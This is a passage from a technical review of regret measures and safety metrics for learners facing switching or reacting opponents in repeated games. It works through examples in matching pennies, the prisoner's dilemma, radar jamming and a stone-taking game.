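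Catching both prey earns 100, most steps without a catch incur a penalty of 1, and an episode ends after 40 steps. The figures would fit a failure rate of about a quarter for PPO and about 2% for OPS-DeMo. But the partner had only two policies, and OPS-DeMo had a trained response to each, while the PPO agent acted only on the current positions. A PPO agent that remembered its partner's recent moves would have been a fairer comparison.

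Setting the "strictness" closer to 1 makes the allowance smaller, so errors build up faster after a switch, but false alarms become more frequent. Higher strictness led to more accurate identification in the predator game, but it would be a poor choice against the 80% opponent in the matching game. There, with a threshold of 5, raising the strictness from 0.8 to 0.99 would cut the detection time only from about 15 rounds to 14, while false alarms would come roughly every 500 rounds instead of every 8,000. High strictness probably suits the predator game better because the trained policies there are less random.

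### Acting on an uncertain identification

A library is less useful if the opponent's strategy is not in it. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues warn in their survey that methods designed for a fixed set of strategies will respond poorly after most switches once the opponent adds a new strategy. In the switching test by Shukla and colleagues, the filter with a fixed library had about 41 more regret than ESL, which updates its library. Removing ESL's beliefs about individual opponents added only 16.8. The fixed library was random, though, so the filter might have had less regret with a well-chosen one.

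Even with a correct library, the learner must act before it is certain which opponent it faces. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) argues that the best response to the most likely opponent can be a bad choice. Suppose the opponent is of type A with probability 0.6 and type B with probability 0.4. A response that earns 1 against A and −2 against B averages −0.2, so a response that earns 0.3 against both is better. The paper adds that changing responses during a game can produce histories absent from the opponent classifier's training data, which may make its identifications less reliable.

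In *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents*, Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022) present GSCU, which learns a numerical description of opponent policies before the game and trains one response policy that takes this description as an input. During play, GSCU updates its belief about the description instead of assigning the opponent to a single type. An adversarial bandit algorithm, from the family that includes Exp3, then chooses between the resulting greedy policy, which exploits the current model, and a fixed conservative one.

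Fu and colleagues prove a better regret guarantee for this combination than for always using either policy. The bandit algorithm has only two options, so it needs few rounds to learn from its own rewards. In the matching game, a greedy policy that always plays the first action earns 0.8 per round if the opponent keeps to its 80% habit, and 0 if it starts to best-respond. The even split earns 0.5 in both cases, so the greedy policy is better when the probability of a best-responding opponent is below 37.5%.

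## What regret and the share of negative rewards can show

Suppose four learners play the matching game for 200 rounds against an opponent who plays its first action 80% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 20% of the time in the last 100. The expected scores are as follows.

| Learner | Reward per round | External regret | Tracking regret | Nash regret | Reward per round in the worse half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
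| Plays its first action throughout | 0.50 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mixes evenly | 0.50 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Changes action ten rounds after the switch | 0.77 | −54 | 6 | −54 | 0.74 |
| Changes action at the switch | 0.80 | −60 | 0 | −60 | 0.80 |

The first two learners have the same score on all three kinds of regret, although one of them does badly for half the game.

### Negative external regret

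The perfect tracker in the last row earns 0.8 per round, while playing either action throughout earns (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5. The tracker's external regret is therefore −0.3 per round.

Li and colleagues state in an appendix that regret cannot be negative against any opponent, and they give this as a reason to prefer external regret to Nash regret. The tracker is a counterexample under their definition of regret for a given sequence of opponent actions. The statement is true of another quantity in their paper, the highest regret over all possible sequences, because one possible sequence repeats a single opponent action, and no learner can beat the best reply to that action. But a simulation measures regret against one particular opponent, so its regret curve can go below zero.

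This seems to have happened in the radar simulations. Liu and colleagues report that OME matched or beat the best fixed strategy against the deterministic jammer. They plot regret for the fixed jammer on logarithmic axes, which cannot show zero or negative values. If they used the same axes for the deterministic jammer, the sharp drop in OME's regret near round 600 may just be the point where it reached zero.

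Li and colleagues chose external regret to measure how well a learner exploits a weak opponent. The measure works against a stationary opponent, where the lowest possible expected regret is zero. But against an opponent who switches, a learner can have zero external regret and still give up 0.3 in reward per round, as the first two learners do.

### Tracking regret and unpredictable opponents

Tracking regret is never negative, and it is zero only if the learner plays a best reply in every round. It is 60 for the learner that never adapts and 6 for the one that adapts after ten rounds. But a high value can also mean that the opponent was impossible to follow.

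Suppose the opponent tosses a coin at the start of each stretch of rounds to decide whether to play its first action 80% or 20% of the time. Suppose also that the learner knows the payoff table, the two possible mixes and the switching times, and sees the opponent's actions. Its best policy is to match whichever action the opponent has played more often in the current stretch. Even with this information, it has to guess in the first round of each stretch, which adds 0.3 to its regret on average, and it makes some mistakes after that.

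| Rounds in each stretch | Lowest possible average tracking regret per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.079 |
| 50 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 |

If the stretches stay the same length, every learner's expected tracking regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A tracking regret of 0.08 per round would be close to the minimum with ten-round stretches but nearly five times the minimum with 50-round stretches. A study that reports tracking regret should therefore include a learner with these advantages as a reference.

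A best-responding opponent causes a similar problem. An even split earns 0.5 per round against it, the most that any learner can guarantee. But the opponent replies with a single action, and the best answer to that action would earn 1, so the safest strategy in the game has a tracking regret of 0.5 per round.

Tracking regret is also hard to measure outside a simulation, because it depends on the opponent's probabilities. A record of real play contains only the actions, so an analyst would first have to estimate those probabilities.

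### Nash regret and safety

Nash regret compares the learner's reward with what it could guarantee against the strongest opponent, so beating a weak opponent makes it negative. Li and colleagues object that "sublinear Nash regret" therefore describes performance poorly. The term covers both a learner whose total Nash regret falls without limit because it exploits its opponent and one that plays the equilibrium and has a total of zero.

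The objection is fair, but it also applies to external regret. In the 200-round example, both benchmarks are 100, so each learner's external regret equals its Nash regret. Reporting the numbers would solve much of the problem, since −60 and 0 are easy to tell apart. A more serious weakness is that Nash regret does not show how much reward a learner missed. A learner that earns 0.55 per round against the 80% opponent has a Nash regret of −0.05 per round, although it could have earned another 0.25.

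The main argument for Nash regret is safety. The bound that O'Donoghue and colleagues prove for UCB holds for any opponent, including one that best-responds to the learner's mixture. If the learner has $K$ actions and the opponent has $m$, with payoffs between 0 and 1, it is

$$\text{Nash}_T \le 1 + 2\sqrt{mKT\ln(2mKT^2)}.$$

In the matching game, this guarantees an expected average reward of at least 0.32 over 10,000 rounds and 0.48 over a million, compared with the equilibrium value of 0.5. Someone defending a network against an unknown intruder may care more about this minimum than about exploiting a careless intruder. The guarantee holds whether or not the intruder knows the payoff table.

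A bound on external regret against every opponent also guarantees a minimum total reward, because Nash regret is never higher than external regret. An algorithm that aims only for low Nash regret can make that regret grow much more slowly, as in Zhang's polylogarithmic result.

### Negative rewards and the position of zero

Suppose one action always pays 1.55, and another pays 2.0 90% of the time and −2.5 otherwise, so both average 1.55. The steady action never gives a negative reward, while the risky one does 10% of the time. Subtracting 1.6 from every payoff in the game would make the steady action's reward always negative, but the risky action's would still be negative only 10% of the time.

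| | Steady action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 1.55 | 2.0 (90%) or −2.5 (10%) |
| Original negative-reward share | 0% | 10% |
| Rewards after subtracting 1.6 | −0.05 | 0.4 (90%) or −4.1 (10%) |
| New negative-reward share | 100% | 10% |

The ranking reverses, although the choice between the two actions has not changed. Regret stays the same, because the subtraction lowers the benchmark and the learner's reward by the same amount. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes regret ten times larger but does not change the share of negative rewards.

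The share of negative rewards is informative when zero marks a real difference in outcomes. For a trader, zero separates profit from loss. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the share is the percentage of rounds lost. A radar operator could set zero at the weakest signal that still allows detection, and the share would then be the percentage of missed detections. An analyst can also calculate the share from the rewards alone, without knowing the payoff table or the opponent's strategy.

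In the 50-round experiment by Li and colleagues, zero has no special meaning, because nothing in the game changes when a reward turns negative. OTS-Hedge had a smaller share of negative rewards than OTS-RM and the same mean reward, but it was not necessarily safer, because its negative rewards could have been larger. The paper's reward histograms show the size of the losses, so they are more useful for judging safety.

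### Bad rounds, bad stretches and slow recoveries

**Lower-tail measures** describe how bad the worst rewards are. One is the average reward in the worst 10% of rounds, which is 1.55 for the steady action and −2.5 for the risky one. Subtracting 1.6 from every payoff lowers both figures by 1.6, so the ranking stays the same.

It also matters whether results are measured by round or by game. Over 1,000 independent rounds, the risky action's average reward would typically be within about 0.04 of the steady action's, so its bad rounds would hardly affect a game's overall result. Individual bad rounds matter if one can be a disaster, such as a missed aircraft. For learners like Exp3, whose regret can vary widely between runs, the worst 10% of games would be more informative than the worst 10% of rounds.

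**Worst-segment reward** is the learner's lowest average reward over any of the opponent's stretches. In the opening example, it is 0.2 for the learner that never changes action and 0.5 for the one that mixes evenly. No kind of regret distinguishes these two learners. The measure can be noisy if the stretches are short, because the lowest of 20 averages may be low by chance.

**Recovery time** is the number of rounds after a switch until the learner's reward is close to that of the new best reply. Suppose one learner loses 0.6 per round for ten rounds and then plays perfectly, while another loses 0.06 per round for 100 rounds. Both have a tracking regret of 6, but the first recovers after ten rounds and the second has a small, lasting loss.

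A single game is usually too noisy to show when a learner has recovered from a switch, but averaging over many switches solves this. Li and colleagues' experiment had 19 switches in each of 100 games, so for each round after a switch, they could have averaged the reward over 1,900 cases.

### When the opponent would have responded differently

External regret takes the opponent's past play as given, although a reacting opponent might have responded differently to other actions.

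In this example, the learner has mixed its actions evenly against the earlier opponent, which counters the learner's previous action with probability 0.8. The table compares what two other ways of playing would earn against the opponent's recorded actions and in a real game.

| Way of playing | Against the recorded opponent | In a real game |
|---|---|---|
| One action throughout | 0.5 per round | 0.2 per round |
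| Alternating between actions | 0.5 per round | 0.8 per round |

External regret uses the first row's 0.5 as its benchmark. This is too high for a learner that actually plays one action throughout and too low for one that alternates.

External regret can penalise good play, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues use a version in which mutual cooperation pays 0.6 each, mutual defection pays 0.2 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 0.6 per round. If the other player's moves are held fixed, constant defection would have earned 1 per round, so each player has an external regret of 0.4 per round. But a constant defector would actually have earned 1 in the first round and 0.2 in every later round, because tit-for-tat would have defected in response.

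Their tracking regret is 0.4 per round as well, because defection is the best reply in every single round.

### Policy regret

Policy regret replaces the recorded opponent with one that responds. Its benchmark is what one fixed action would have earned if the learner had played it from the start:

$$\text{Policy}_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^T f\big(a, y_t^{(a)}\big) - G_T,$$

where $y_t^{(a)}$ is the distribution the opponent would have used in round $t$ after seeing only action $a$. Against tit-for-tat, the benchmark is 0.6 per round from constant cooperation, and the cooperating player has no policy regret.

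The deterministic jammer, which copies the first and third frequencies of the last two pulses, shows how much an opponent's responses can matter. If the radar played at random, any fixed pulse would appear from the record to lose about a third of its sub-pulses. In a real game, a radar that always transmitted on 22 MHz would lose every sub-pulse. One that repeated 6, 6, 14, 6 MHz would face 6, 14, 6, 14 and lose only the first sub-pulse, or 25%.

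Policy regret uses that 25% as its benchmark because it is the lowest loss possible with a fixed pulse, even though cycling through the frequencies would avoid the jammer completely. The same problem arises in the matching game. Against the opponent that counters the learner's last action, mixing evenly gives a policy regret of −0.3 per round, even though alternating would earn 0.3 more.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues also argue that the usual conditions for low policy regret are too restrictive for games. A 2012 version by Arora and colleagues assumes that the reward depends only on the learner's last few actions. Even an opponent that remembers only one round can violate this assumption. If it cooperates only when both players cooperated in the previous round, a single defection by the learner makes it defect forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next. A 2018 version for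 games assumes that the opponent hardly responds to recent play, which excludes tit-for-tat and the jammers.

### Repeated Policy Regret

The alternative proposed by Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, Repeated Policy Regret (RP-Regret), compares the learner with strategies that can change over time and respond to history. In terms of rewards, it is

$$\text{RP}_T = \max_{\hat\pi_1,\ldots,\hat\pi_T} G_T(\hat\pi_1,\ldots,\hat\pi_T) - G_T.$$

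The first term is the expected total reward the learner would have received by following the rules $\hat\pi_1,\ldots,\hat\pi_T$ while the opponent applied its same rules to the new history. The benchmark can therefore include alternating in the matching game or cycling through the radar's frequencies.

Without limits on the comparison strategy and the opponent, no learner can guarantee sublinear RP-Regret. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that two conditions are necessary in general:

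- **The comparison strategy must change slowly.** Its changes over the game must add up to less than order $T$. Otherwise it could follow an opponent's random choices from round to round, which no learner can do.
- **The comparison strategy and the opponent must have imperfect memory.** An opponent with perfect memory could cooperate forever or defect forever depending on the learner's first action. A learner that guessed wrong could never repair the damage.

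Even when players have short memories, old rounds can still affect play because players can carry old information forward in their actions, as with the opponent that never forgives a defection. The paper therefore uses a stronger condition, exponential decay, with a constant $\gamma$ below 1. If two histories agree on the last $L$ rounds, the probability of any action after one history must be at least $1-\gamma^{L+1}$ times its probability after the other. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and three matching rounds, this factor is about 0.94.

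The exponential decay condition excludes strict tit-for-tat, whose probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1, and also excludes strict alternation as a comparison strategy. The opponent that counters the learner's last action satisfies the condition with $\gamma = 0.75$. A comparison strategy with the same $\gamma$ can switch actions at most 80% of the time, so the benchmark falls from 0.8 to 0.68 per round.

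One of the algorithms minimises RP-Regret directly against opponents whose rules change slowly, but it also requires every player to have a limited memory and to give every action some minimum probability. A tit-for-tat player who makes a random mistake in 10% of rounds would qualify. To bring average regret down to $\varepsilon$, the theorem requires a number of rounds of order $1/\varepsilon^4$, multiplied by the total change in the opponent's and comparison strategies. Halving the target therefore takes 16 times as many rounds if that total stays the same.

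This algorithm also uses the opponent's action probabilities for every possible history, which it receives after each round. That is far more information than the opponent's last action, so the guarantee does not apply to either kind of feedback in the two central studies.

A second algorithm minimises a simpler version of the measure, which considers deviations in one round at a time. Its guarantee for two players requires $\gamma$ to be at most 1/8. An action that the opponent plays half the time after one history must then have a probability of at least 0.4375 after every other, so the opponent can react only weakly. The researchers tested this method in self-play in the Stag Hunt, where two players earn 1 each by hunting a stag together or 0.5 each by hunting hares, and found that it could lead players towards hunting the stag. Because the test concerns cooperation between two learners,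 it provides little evidence about recovery from an opponent's switch.

### Choosing a strategy for the next game

All these kinds of regret measure performance in games already played. They do not show whether a strategy will still work next time if the opponent has been learning from it. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study a player who tries strategies in practice games and then selects one or none for the next game.

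The example is a game with eight stones in which players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent starts by taking two. If the player also takes two, the opponent faces four stones and can win by taking one. The player then wins only if the opponent makes a mistake here, which becomes less likely each time the position comes up.

Suppose the probability that the opponent makes a mistake starts at 80% and shrinks by 1% of its current value after each game. Over 50 practice games, the player would win about 63% on average, but its chance of winning the next game would be 48%. If the player had only one strategy to choose from, its policy regret would be zero throughout, because the benchmark would use the same strategy.

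More practice gives the player more evidence but also gives the opponent more time to adapt. Lyu and Xu prove that a stopping rule based only on the visible results cannot be both safe and useful. An opponent that sees the same results knows when the player will stop and can fix its own weakness just before the next game. The player therefore needs private randomness in its stopping time.

SPAR adds up evidence that a strategy's chance of winning exceeds a target, and stops when the total passes a secret random threshold. If the player accepts a 5% risk of selecting a strategy that has fallen below the target, the player can have at most a 5% chance of selecting at any particular time, and so needs at least 19 possible stopping times to have a 95% chance of making a selection. The number of practice games needed grows like $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted risk, compared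 with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for an ordinary test against an unchanging opponent.

The safety guarantee assumes that a strategy that has fallen below the target will not rise above it again while the player keeps using that strategy. For the method to be useful as well as safe, some strategy must start above the target and lose its advantage slowly.

Lyu and Xu tested a version of the method that handles several strategies on 21 recorded rock-paper-scissors matches against a bot that learns how a player moves from one choice to the next. Starting from round 100 of each match, the method searched for a strategy with at least a 55% chance of winning the next round. With up to 80 more rounds, it correctly selected one in 8.8% of replays, compared with 4.8% for a standard likelihood-ratio test. With up to 200 more rounds, its success rate fell to 1.6%, and the other methods never made a selection.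 The higher limit lengthened the first trial from 2 rounds to 32, which gave the bot more time to learn the strategy.

### Measures by type of opponent

In the table below, "reacting" covers both history-dependent and best-responding opponents.

| Measure | Stationary opponent | Scheduled-switching opponent | Reacting opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| External regret | Detects failure to find the best action | Detects doing worse than the best single action; misses slow recovery | Detects a better single action on the record; misses how the opponent would have responded |
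| Tracking regret | Same as external regret | Detects slow recovery; misses whether any learner could have been faster | Detects poor replies in the current round; misses later gains, such as cooperation |
| Nash regret | Detects earning less than the equilibrium value; misses failure to exploit | Detects the same over the whole game; misses bad stretches that good ones offset | Detects exploitation by the opponent; misses failure to exploit a predictable rule |
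| Negative-reward share | Detects how often rewards fall below zero; misses their size | Detects the same; misses when the losses occur | Detects the same; misses whether the learner's own play provoked them |
| Lower-tail reward | Detects rare, large losses; misses typical performance | Detects severe losses; misses whether a switch caused them | Detects severe losses; misses whether other play would have prevented them |
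| Worst-segment reward | Adds nothing to average reward | Detects a bad stretch; misses how quickly the learner improved within it | Detects a bad stretch if the rule changes at known times; misses the effect of the learner's own play |
| Recovery time | Does not apply | Detects slow adaptation; misses the size of the loss | Detects slow adaptation to a new rule; misses poor play under an unchanged one |
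| Policy regret | Same as external regret | Same as external regret | Detects a better single action after allowing for responses; misses better changing strategies |
| Repeated Policy Regret | Same as external regret | Close to tracking regret if switches are rare | Detects better ways of responding; misses strategies that its conditions exclude |
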